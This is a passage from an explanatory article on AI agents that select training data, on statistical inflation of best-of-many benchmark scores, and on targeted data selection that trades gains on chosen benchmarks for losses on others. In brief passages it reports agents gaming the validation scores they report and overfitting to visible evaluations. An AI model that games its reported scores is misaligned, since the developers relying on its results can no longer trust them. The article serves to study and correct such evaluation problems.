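DataMaster closed about 59% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's. Some of this gain probably came from teaching the model the expected answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, yet the base model scored only 18.75%. The agent raised the GPQA score by adding science, reasoning and medical exam data step by step, which would help with both knowledge and format.

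The two averages are not quite comparable, because DataMaster searched separately for each benchmark. Its average comes from seven specialised models, while Alibaba's comes from one model that handles all seven tasks.

The strongest competing system on PostTrainBench, DataFlex, averaged 19.09%. DataFlex adjusts the mix and weight of examples during training rather than searching for data, and Du and colleagues gave it the best datasets that DataMaster had found. They conclude from the 12-point difference between the two systems that the quality of the data matters more than how it is scheduled during training, but this does not follow because both systems used the same data. The comparison suggests that data selected under one training procedure can be much less useful under another.

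Du and colleagues also removed DataMaster's components one at a time on ten of the Kaggle contests. The full system raised the medal rate from 50% to 90%. The rate reached only 80% without the finding nodes and 70% without the training nodes. Without memory, the medal rate stayed at 50% and the gold medal rate at 20%. About 29% of the nodes in that version beat the starting score, but none by enough to win another medal. In a search this short, keeping track of earlier attempts mattered more than access to outside data, though ten contests are too few to measure either effect precisely.

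The choice of agent also matters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-Plus in place of GLM-5, the PostTrainBench average stayed at around 30%, but with GPT-5.4 it fell to 14.64%. GPT-5.4 may have done less work at each node, since it used its tools about 11 times per node, compared with 41 for GLM-5.

### Curation-Bench: how agents use their attempts

A final score gives little information about how an agent searched. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) built Curation-Bench to study the search process. It fixes the model, the training settings and the evaluation, and records every policy the agent tries.

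In the main experiment, the candidate pool contains 665,000 examples, mostly questions and answers about images. The agent chooses 10,000 of them to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. It can inspect the pool and write any selection program. After each submission, it receives the model's scores on eight benchmarks and their average. It has ten rounds to improve the average, and the session's result is the best average it achieved.

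The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best of ten reached 32.5. Kang and colleagues then tested general-purpose coding agents without advice on selecting data. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over its sessions, Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3, and agents based on the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 33.2 and 32.8. On average, Claude Code achieved 59% of the full pool's gain with 1.5% of the data.

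Two published selection methods designed for this kind of model, ICONS and ARDS, scored 33.3 and 33.2. These scores may understate how well the methods work, because Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from the larger selections that the methods' creators had released. LESS, the gradient-based method, is a harder test for the agent because the researchers ran it for this exact task. It scored 33.6, and its selection step used about as much computation as ten rounds of the agent's search. The best agent only tied with LESS, but it had the advantage that nobody had to adapt it to the task.

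The gain varied between settings. With two other models, and with a different pool of examples, Claude Code beat random selection by only 0.4 points each time. It did much better when filtering pairs of images and captions to pretrain a model from scratch. Its selection averaged 0.166 across 38 tasks, against 0.147 for the strongest standard filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered pool.

The agents mostly made small adjustments. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the number of examples from each source, which scored 33.06, and spent most of the remaining rounds changing the proportions. With 2,500 examples from COCO, a collection of photographs, and 1,875 from each of the other image sources, the score was 33.63. With 3,000 and 1,750, the score was 32.95. The final policy, which took slightly more examples from two other sources, scored 33.74.

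Codex also spent rounds changing random seeds, which determine the examples a policy draws. One new seed lowered the score of its best mix from 33.27 to 32.40, a change as large as many of the improvements the agents credited to better policies.

Kang and colleagues tested whether four kinds of additional instructions would broaden the search. They used a language model to label each round by whether the agent tried a new type of policy and whether the round was shallow, meaning a local adjustment with little reasoning behind it. The table gives the results for Claude Code.

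| Instructions | Mean score | Best score | Rounds with a new type of policy | Shallow rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Must justify each change with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

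Optional advice barely changed the scores. The agents mentioned more ambitious ideas in their plans and then went back to adjusting proportions, which is easier to program and often brings a small gain. Requiring evidence made the agent's reasoning look much better but lowered its score.

The best policy in the experiment came from one session in which Claude Code was required to adapt a published method. After several failures, it selected the examples on which the model had a high loss, since the model had the most left to learn from them. It then removed those with the very highest loss, which were more likely to be incoherent or wrong. This policy scored 34.9, compared with 34.5 for 100,000 examples selected by ICONS and 34.1 for the same number selected by ARDS. However, the mean across sessions with the same instructions was 34.0, only 0.3 points above the mean with no guidance, and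 the worst session scored 32.6, about the same as the best random selection.

Longer searches also helped. The average result kept rising without a clear plateau when Kang and colleagues extended sessions from 10 rounds to 50. The gains came gradually when agents had no extra guidance. When agents were required to adapt published methods, the best score came within the first ten rounds, and further rounds mainly helped weaker sessions catch up. A session's best score can never fall, so some increase would occur even if the agent learned nothing from earlier rounds. Still, Kang and colleagues make a reasonable case that a developer who has run out of good data can devote computation to searching for better ways to use it.

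### CaliMem: predicting the score before seeing it

Li and colleagues, whose biological experiments showed how much the best recipe depends on the model, also studied what agents conclude from their results. They gave a basic agent, much like those in Curation-Bench, a memory with two parts. The *evidence* lists every policy the agent has tried, its score, and facts about the data. The *claims* are the conclusions the agent draws from that evidence and reads before every decision.

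One agent recorded a claim that was broader than its test supported. In a task on identifying cell types, the agent's best policy kept only cells whose labels a classifier could predict with confidence. When the agent added a rule to balance the number of cells of each type, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent recorded that balancing does not help, which discouraged it from trying balancing again. But it had only tested balancing with that filter, and balancing might have worked with a different filter or none at all.

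CaliMem, short for calibrated memory, adds a prediction. Before each training run, the agent must commit to an expected score ŷ, list the evidence and claims behind it, and state what outcome would count against them. Once the actual score y is known, the agent calculates two differences:

r = y − ŷ

Δ = y − y*

where y* is the best score so far. Δ determines whether to keep the policy, and r, the prediction error, prompts the agent to reconsider its claims. In the cell-type example, an agent that expected balancing to add 0.01 would have predicted 0.870. Δ is then −0.007, so the agent rejects the policy, and r is −0.017, so it also has to explain why its reasoning failed. It might conclude that balancing hurts when combined with the confidence filter, which leaves other combinations open. Li and colleagues adapted this second half of the example from another run, so it illustrates how the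 method should work and does not document an actual case.

The two differences can also have opposite signs. If the best score so far is 0.80 and the agent predicts 0.90 but gets 0.83, it keeps the policy because the score improved, but it still has to correct a claim because the prediction was too high.

Li and colleagues compared CaliMem with the basic agent on five types of biological problem and three post-training tasks, using six language models as the agent. CaliMem did better in 47 of the 48 comparisons. It had an unfair advantage on two of the types of biological problem, because only CaliMem could also change which genes the trained model used. CaliMem won all 36 comparisons in which both could change only the selection of examples.

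Most of the gains were modest. When Opus 4.8 chose 10,000 of about 271,000 examples to train Llama-2-7B, the trained model scored 44.51% with the basic agent and 46.07% with CaliMem. It scored 42.44% with random selection and 45.70% with the whole pool. On a programming task, CaliMem's best selection scored 59.72%, below the 62.03% from training on the whole pool of 5 million examples. CaliMem also improved faster, passing the basic agent's final score within five rounds in the four settings for which Li and colleagues plot progress by round.

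Memory and prediction seem to work best together. On protein problems, memory alone raised the basic agent's score by 0.44 points, prediction alone lowered it by 0.09, and adding prediction to memory raised it by another 0.54. A prediction error is useful mainly if the agent keeps a lasting record of what it learned. Batch integration showed a similar pattern with larger gains, but it is one of the problems in which CaliMem could also change the genes.

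Agents can still overgeneralise even with the prediction step. After 11 rounds on one cell-type task, a CaliMem agent wrote that it fully understood the problem. It said that only keeping clearly labelled cells had helped, and that it had settled every other choice, including how to score the cells. In round 13 it tried a new way of fitting the scorer, and the result rose from 89.84 to 90.45. Two further refinements raised it to 91.27.

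Some of the policies that CaliMem found went beyond adjusting settings. In a task on the human protein PTEN, the agent first chose variants that covered as many different kinds of protein change as possible. The trained model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.319 with the measured effects, worse than the 0.338 from random selection. Using only the data and a series of scores, the agent worked out that its rule tended to select unusual variants whose measurements were often unreliable. It discarded the quarter of variants whose measured effects were hardest to predict, then applied the same rule to the rest. The correlation rose to 0.403, compared with 0.359 when training on the whole pool.

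Li and colleagues also tested whether the memory contained knowledge that another agent could use. They froze it partway through a search and had a new agent use it to predict the scores of later policies. The predictions generally improved when the memory covered more rounds. But a longer memory also ends closer to the policy being predicted, and late policies often differ little from ones already tried, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the knowledge is real, it concerns how one model's score responds to changes in one pool of data.

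### Better data for which tasks?

All three systems show that the loop can improve the score it optimises. Sampling error may explain some of the smaller gains, since each result is the best of several noisy attempts, but it could not plausibly explain the rise in arithmetic accuracy from 9% to 49%.

None of the headline results measures whether the selected data would help with tasks other than those used in the search. DataMaster's results come from the benchmarks it searched on. In Curation-Bench, the eight benchmarks that guide the agent also provide its final score. Li and colleagues set aside separate test data for several biological problems, but the results they report for CaliMem are the scores the agent received during its search. Testing on benchmarks not used in the search would show how much of each gain carries over to other tasks.

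Agents improved scores for dozens of combinations of models and data, from protein measurements to programming, but in each case they ran a new search with a new target. The variety of these experiments is good evidence that an agent can fit data to whatever target it receives, but not that data fitted to one target suits another.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A biologist predicting the effects of changes to one protein has a goal close to what the benchmark measures, and mainly needs to check the result on new measurements. A developer of a general-purpose assistant uses a benchmark such as GSM8K as a sample of a much wider range of abilities, so a gain only on GSM8K would be of little use.

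Such trade-offs may occur even among the benchmarks in a search suite. The final policy in the Claude Code session described earlier beat the random selection by 1.4 points on average. But on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge using images, it scored 30.0%, compared with about 31.8% for both the random selection and the model before training. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, it scored 24.7%, down from 25.7% before training. Chance could explain differences of this size, but the agent kept the policy because the average had risen, and would have done so even if the losses were real. A loss on a benchmark outside the suite would not have affected the average.

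Kang and colleagues list overfitting to visible evaluations among the common failures of these agents. They recommend held-out tests and a review of any dataset an agent produces before anyone relies on it. As a first check on DataMaster, Du and colleagues could run the model trained on the data the agent chose for GPQA on the other six benchmarks, which would need no further training.

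## Noise and the best score of many attempts

An agent that searches for data tries many policies and reports the one with the best score. That score is usually too high, even without cheating, because the best-scoring policy tends to benefit from luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this a selection effect, or the winner's curse. The second name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

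Some of the luck comes from the random seed used in training, and some from the test, because another set of equally hard questions would suit the model better or worse. A simple model of a score therefore has two parts:

S = G + ε

G is the policy's true value, its average score over endless repetitions with new seeds and new questions of the same kind. The noise ε differs with each repetition and averages zero. G is a benchmark score, so it is not the same as V, the wider usefulness a developer wants.

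### How far luck lifts the best score

Suppose k policies all have the same true value, and the noise in their scores is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best score falls below a given level only if all k scores do. If one score has probability Φ(x) of falling below a level x standard deviations above the mean, all k fall below it with probability Φ(x)^k. The slope of that function is the probability density of the best score, and averaging over it gives

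E[best score] = G + c_k σ, where c_k = ∫ x · k Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

and φ is the bell curve itself. A computer can evaluate the integral for any k.

| Number of equal policies (k) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lift of the best score (c_k), in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The lift grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 10 to 50 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. The lift is also smaller if the policies share some of their noise. For example, an easy set of questions raises every policy's score without helping to decide the winner. If the noise in any two scores has correlation ρ, the lift is c_k σ√(1 − ρ).

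### How much of a high score to believe

Real policies differ, so a high score is some evidence of a good policy. Suppose their true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ_G, and the noise has standard deviation σ_ε. The expected true value of a policy that scored s is then

E[G given S = s] = μ + σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²) × (s − μ)

This is the best straight-line prediction of G from S. Its slope is the covariance of G and S divided by the variance of S. Because the noise is unrelated to G, the covariance is σ_G², and the variance of S is σ_G² plus the variance of the noise. The slope is therefore the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean.

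In an invented example, a team tests ten policies whose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 1, using a test whose noise has a standard deviation of 2. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so the best score should be about 50 + 1.54 × 2.24 = 53.4. Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from differences in true value, so the winner's expected true value is 50 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 50.7. The team would report a gain of 3.4 points over the average policy, but the expected true gain is 0.7.

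The team should still choose the top scorer, since shrinkage does not change the order. But noise also makes the search less effective. With a perfect test, the team would have found the policy with the highest true score, about 51.5.

### Checking the scores in Curation-Bench

Kang and colleagues tested ten random selections, whose scores averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For these values, the formula predicts a best score of about 32.4 and a worst of about 31.4. The actual best and worst scores were 32.5 and 31.5.

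An agent in Curation-Bench also gets ten attempts. If its policies were no better than random selection, its best score would still be about 0.5 points above the random average. Claude Code's average result of 33.7 was 1.8 points above the random average, so noise of this size explains roughly a quarter of the gain. Kimi K2.5 reached 32.8, and noise could explain about half of its gain.

The scores from individual rounds are stronger evidence that the agents found better data. In the Claude Code session whose final policy scored 33.74, the ten scores averaged 33.1, which is 1.2 points above random selection. This average does not depend on choosing the highest score. The ten scores in a Codex session averaged 32.8.

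Shrinkage can also be applied to the ten scores from the same Claude Code session, which have a variance of 0.28. If noise accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of that, real differences account for 0.19, and the fraction in the formula is 0.68. The winner's estimated true value is then about 33.5 instead of 33.74. This is a rough estimate, because ten scores are too few to estimate the variance precisely, and the agent built its later policies on its earlier ones.

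The noise may also be larger than 0.3. The Codex mix that fell from 33.27 to 32.40 with a new seed scored 32.11 after another change of seeds. In another Claude Code session, the best policy so far scored 33.12, and a rerun with a new seed scored 32.32. Claude Code correctly attributed the difference to the seed in its log, but then proposed trying another one to see "whether higher seeds produce better draws". Such falls are expected from the winner's curse, because the agents reran policies that had scored unusually well. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate for the policy that scored 33.74 drops to about 33.2.

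The noise also doesn't always follow a bell curve. One Claude Code policy used 8,000 examples and scored 33.72. When the agent increased this to 9,000 in the same proportions, the score fell to 32.67, entirely because of an 8.6-point drop on MMMU, one of the eight benchmarks. Occasional jumps like this make a single run less reliable than you would expect from the standard deviation.

The finding that the agents beat random selection in the main experiment still holds, but closer comparisons are less certain. The 33.6 for LESS is the average of three independent runs, while Claude Code's 33.7 is an average of winning scores, so Claude Code's lead would probably disappear if the winning policies were rerun. If the noise is similar with other models and data, the gains of 0.4 points there are no larger than chance would produce when picking the best of ten equally good policies.

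The study's best policy, which scored 34.9, also needs a rerun. Three other policies in the same session that favoured high-loss examples each scored 33.7. The best policy may well be better than those three, but its 0.4-point lead over ICONS, which scored 34.5 with ten times as much data, is within the range of noise.

### Three questions on GPQA

Du and colleagues highlight that DataMaster beat Alibaba's instruct model on GPQA, by 31.02% to 30.35%. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) specifies GPQA's main set, which has 448 questions. The scores correspond to 139 and 136 correct answers, a gap of three questions.

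If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.31 and n = 448, that is 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is 3.1 points, more than four times the gap.

Both models answered the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise. The standard error of the gap then depends on how many questions exactly one model got right. But even with just 21 such questions, split 12 to 9 in DataMaster's favour, the standard error would be √21, or 4.6 questions.

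The selection effect also favours DataMaster, because the agent chose its data using scores on this benchmark. Its search had at most 40 rounds, and rounds spent finding datasets returned no score. If 20 rounds returned a score and the policies were equally good, the best score would be 1.87 × 2.2 = 4.1 points too high with independent noise, or 2.9 points with a correlation of 0.5. Picking the better of two equal policies would add 1.2 points with independent noise, which is more than the gap. The result is consistent with a tie or a small lead for Alibaba's model.

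Repeating the whole search would add variation. Rank and colleagues ran several agents three times on each task and averaged the GPQA scores over four base models. The standard deviation of that average between runs was 5.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.1 for GPT-5.2. Du and colleagues' results table gives one score per benchmark and no error bars.

Rank and colleagues make a similar claim. They report that an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, against 31% for Google's official version, and call this a substantial gain. The two-point gain is less than one standard error of the difference, and it was a standout result among 22 agent set-ups.

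The same caution applies when an agent scores lower than the official model. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, the official instruct model scored 33.26% and the best of three general-purpose agents scored 30.47%, a gap that is also smaller than its standard error. The weakest of the three agents scored 16.07%, which is clearly worse.

Noise cannot explain DataMaster's gain of 55 questions over its starting score of 18.75%, which was worse than guessing. Rank and colleagues gave the same base model a few worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 26.0% without further training. The two teams may have used different settings, but the comparison suggests that more than half of DataMaster's gain came from learning to answer in the expected format. The remaining 5 points are not far above what selecting the best of many attempts could add.

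### Private entries on a public leaderboard

People can create the same selection effect by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, ahead of the release of Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

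To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. But a company could have published only the higher score and moved up several places. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies, with as many votes each, would score about 21 points too high.

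Companies normally test variants that really differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated private testing, but reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

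A published score is misleading in this way whenever readers do not know how many attempts preceded it, whether the score belongs to the best of 27 data mixtures or the best of 27 chatbots.

### Why adaptive reuse is worse

The calculations above assume that somebody listed all the policies before seeing any score. An agent instead uses each score to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of a test set. This can inflate scores much faster.

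Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 40 sets of random answers to a test with 448 yes-or-no questions. The best set should score about 55%, but the person can use the scores to build a better one. They reverse all the answers in any set that scored below 50%, which gives every set a slight advantage on these questions, and then answer each question by majority vote. The combined answers should score about 59%. With 400 sets, they should reach about 77%, compared with 57% for the best single set, though the person would still get 50% on new questions.

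An agent choosing training data can't vote on the answers, but it accumulates changes that each happened to raise the score, so the luck in them can add up in a similar way.

Mathematical bounds show how much protection a test set offers. For a single model and n questions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score is off by more than a margin m to 2e^(−2nm²). With k models fixed in advance, the probability that at least one score is off by more than m is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ gives

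m = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

This guarantee fails if earlier test results influence later models, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version that still holds. It replaces k with the number of different models the search could have produced across every possible sequence of feedback.

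The table applies these bounds to 448 questions with a tolerated risk of 5%. A test of this size has 449 possible scores, so the 40th model could depend on any of 449³⁹ sequences of earlier scores. If the agent learns only whether each model beat the best so far, there are 2³⁹ sequences, because the first model always counts as an improvement.

| Use of the test | Models to allow for | Margin of error |
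|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 6.4 points |
| 40 models fixed in advance | 40 | 9.1 points |
| 40 adaptive attempts with yes-or-no feedback | 2³⁹ | 18.5 points |
| 40 adaptive attempts with full scores | 449³⁹ | 52 points |

A margin of 52 points guarantees almost nothing. The bound covers even a search designed to exploit the test, so an agent's scores need not be 52 points too high. Using new questions for every attempt would restore the margin of 9.1 points but would take 40 × 448 = 17,920 questions.

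Some algorithms need fewer test questions because they limit how much each reported score reveals about the test. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the number of questions needed with such algorithms grows with the square root of the number of attempts, which is close to the best any efficient algorithm can do in general. One such algorithm, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), stops reporting scores once too many results from the training data have failed to hold up on the test.

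### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with much less damage than these bounds allow. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting across Kaggle competitions. Entrants in these competitions see their scores on part of the test data, and the final ranking uses the rest. Bertran and colleagues summarise this work as showing that improvements on the old tests largely carried over to fresh data.

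One reason may be that successful methods are simple. A researcher may see thousands of scores but end up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. Such a list can capture little about the quirks of particular test questions. Under the bound, if a search could only end with one of 1,000 recipes, the margin for 448 questions would be 10.9 points, however many scores the researcher had seen.

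Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation with Claude-based agents on eight machine learning tasks. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. A second agent summarised the first agent's method in a very short prompt, and a third tried to reproduce the result from only that prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens largely preserved performance. For one language model with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough, but results got much worse at 8. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

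This is good evidence that agents making many queries do not automatically overfit, but the result depended on restricting their access to the validation data. When the researchers gave agents that data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This gap disappeared when new agents worked from short prompts.

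The reassurance applies best to data agents that write simple policies. Many policies in Curation-Bench only set how many examples to take from each source. A policy that selects examples individually can be far more complex. Specifying an arbitrary set of 10,000 examples out of 665,000 takes about 75,000 bits, while the answer key to 448 four-option questions takes only 896 bits. An agent cannot learn the key from a few dozen overall scores, but it could if it also saw which questions the model got wrong.

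Test size matters too, because scores on larger tests are less noisy. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Their ImageNet task had 25,000, which gives a score of 75% a standard error of 0.27 points, about an eighth of the error on GPQA. Large improvements can carry over to new data even when the order of the top few entries is mostly luck, and late in a search an agent often chooses between policies that differ by a fraction of a point.

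Relying on validation scores also appears to hurt agents' results. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on Kaggle-style tasks in which choosing an agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice. The figure overstates the loss, though, because choosing by test score also favours entries that scored well on the test by luck.

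## Gains on the chosen benchmarks, losses on others

A developer could remove nearly all the luck from a score by using enough test questions and training runs, but the score would still measure only the tasks in the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, by a team at Apple, is the most direct study of this limit. Other groups had moved towards popular benchmarks by trial and error, whereas the Apple team openly chose data to match named benchmarks in a single step, then tested the resulting models on different ones.

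### Ranking web pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions

The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts with training questions from the target benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, the team ranks all 10 million documents from most to least similar. A document's score is its best rank across all questions.

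Suppose the two target questions are why ice floats and how a story about a kitchen fire continues. The pool has five documents.

| Document | Rank for the ice question | Rank for the story question | Best rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lesson on density | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Blog post about a burnt dinner | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Magazine article on kitchen science | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
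| Encyclopaedia entry on the Arctic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Short story set on a ship | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

If there is room for two documents, BETR keeps the physics lesson and the blog post. A rule based on the average would put the magazine article first, although it is not the closest match for either question. In the real experiment, models trained on data chosen by best rank averaged 62.2 on the target benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for models trained on data chosen by average relevance.

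The team used more than 14,000 benchmark questions. To reach the top tenth of the sample, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest, out of 10 million, to at least one question. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so most were on related subjects and not near copies.

Finally, the team trains a fastText classifier to recognise documents from the top tenth, applies it to the whole pool, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. This classifier is right only about 75% of the time. Another classifier, trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary web text, was right 99.5% of the time but chose worse data, with an average score of 59.7. The team suspects that this task was so easy that the classifier learned little about which pages are useful.

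### How much the targeted benchmarks improved

The team chose ten standard benchmarks as targets, including MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, three sets of science questions, and LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage from a novel. They call this set Core, but it differs from the 22-task CORE average in *DataComp-LM*.

The BETR researchers trained more than 500 models on different selections of data and fitted curves to predict the score at each computing budget. On lightly cleaned web text from *DataComp-LM*, models trained on the *DataComp-LM* filter's selection needed 1.8 times as much computation as those trained on BETR's to reach the same average on the ten targets. On Nemotron-CC, a web collection that includes text rephrased by language models, they needed 2.5 times as much, and models trained on Nemotron-CC's own high-quality selection needed 2.8 times as much.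 Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much on both collections.

The benefit varied widely between tasks. On Nemotron-CC, the saving over unfiltered text was 10.4-fold for ARC Easy but only 1.8-fold for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. This is plausibly because particular pages contain the facts needed for ARC Easy's science questions, while a model can learn to interpret pronouns from almost any prose.

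Leaked test questions do not explain these gains. BETR scored 62.3 when it used the benchmarks' training questions as targets and 62.4 when it used the test questions. Removing web passages that overlapped with the tests lowered the score from 62.5 to 62.3. Ten training runs on the same data with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.24, so both differences could be due to chance.

### The ranking reverses on other benchmarks

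The team then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the ten targets and 39 other benchmarks. The team also built datasets aimed at those 39.

| Pool | Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* web text | None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| *DataComp-LM* web text | *DataComp-LM* filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| *DataComp-LM* web text | BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
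| *DataComp-LM* web text | BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | None | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC high quality | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | *DataComp-LM* filter | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at the 39 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at the ten | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On both pools, the data aimed at the ten standard benchmarks did best on them but came third on the other 39. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. The winner's curse can't be the cause, because BETR does not try many datasets and keep the one that scores best. The researchers did not estimate how much chance affects the average on the 39, but the gap between the *DataComp-LM* filter and the data aimed at the ten was similar on the two pools (2.1 and 1.9 points).

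Whether this counts as a loss depends on the comparison. On Nemotron-CC, the data aimed at the ten targets still beat unfiltered text on the other 39 benchmarks by 3.5 points. On the *DataComp-LM* pool, it only tied with unfiltered text overall. Scores rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points in reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, language understanding and world knowledge, but fell by 1.7 points in symbolic problem solving, a group of 15 benchmarks on arithmetic, logic and algorithms. None of the ten targets mainly tests these skills. Much of the loss was therefore a gain that broader selection would have brought, and only part of it was a decline relative to unfiltered text.

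The *DataComp-LM* filter also had an advantage on the 39 benchmarks. They all come from the test suite that its developers used, so the developers' trial and error had already steered the filter towards some of the same tasks.

### Aiming at one benchmark at a time

To see the trade-offs more clearly, the Apple team built a separate dataset for each of the ten targets and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each. The table shows the results for four of these datasets, for unfiltered text, and for data aimed at all ten targets.

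| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 27.4 | 71.2 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 68.2 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| LAMBADA | 53.1 | 26.2 | 75.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

A model trained on data selected for HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 27.4 from unfiltered text. Guessing gives 25, and selecting for MMLU itself gave 53.0. But selecting for HellaSwag lowered the TriviaQA score from 33.7 with unfiltered text to 15.6. Five of the ten single-target datasets had a lower overall average than unfiltered text.

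*Organize the Web* (2025) helps to explain why the targets conflict. It sorted web pages by topic and format, then looked for the best mixture for a given benchmark. For MMLU, that mixture had much more science and technology, history and health, and favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it had more pages about hobbies, homes, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. Because the training budget is fixed, adding pages that help on one benchmark leaves less room for pages that help on the other.

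The single-target models are better described as specialists in a family of tasks than as models that exploit a single benchmark, because their gains extended to related tests. Selecting data for ARC Easy raised the score on the harder ARC Challenge from 39.0 to 49.8 and the score on MMLU from 27.4 to 48.1. Models trained on data selected for WinoGrande scored as well on LAMBADA as models trained on data selected for LAMBADA.

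The results also give a rough estimate of how much performance a developer loses by training one general model instead of ten specialists. The single model aimed at all ten benchmarks averages 62.3, while using the right specialist for each benchmark would average 65.0, a difference of 2.7 points.

### Two repetitions by other groups

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran BETR on two web collections that are already considered high quality, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They aimed it at seven benchmarks and held out four others. They also tested a filter of their own, which looks only at words. It tries to reduce the cross-entropy

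H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over the words w in the benchmarks

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark text and P(w) its share of the training text. If a benchmark used just two words, equally often, and each made up 1/1,024 of the training text, H would be 10 bits. Doubling both shares would lower it to 9. The filter calculates how H would change if each document were absent, and keeps the 20% of documents that do most to lower it.

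The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, compared with a random selection from the same collection. Each figure is based on three training runs per method.

| Collection and model size | BETR, seven targets | BETR, four others | Word filter, seven targets | Word filter, four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.3 billion | +4.1 | −5.2 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| DCLM, 3.3 billion | +2.6 | −5.1 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
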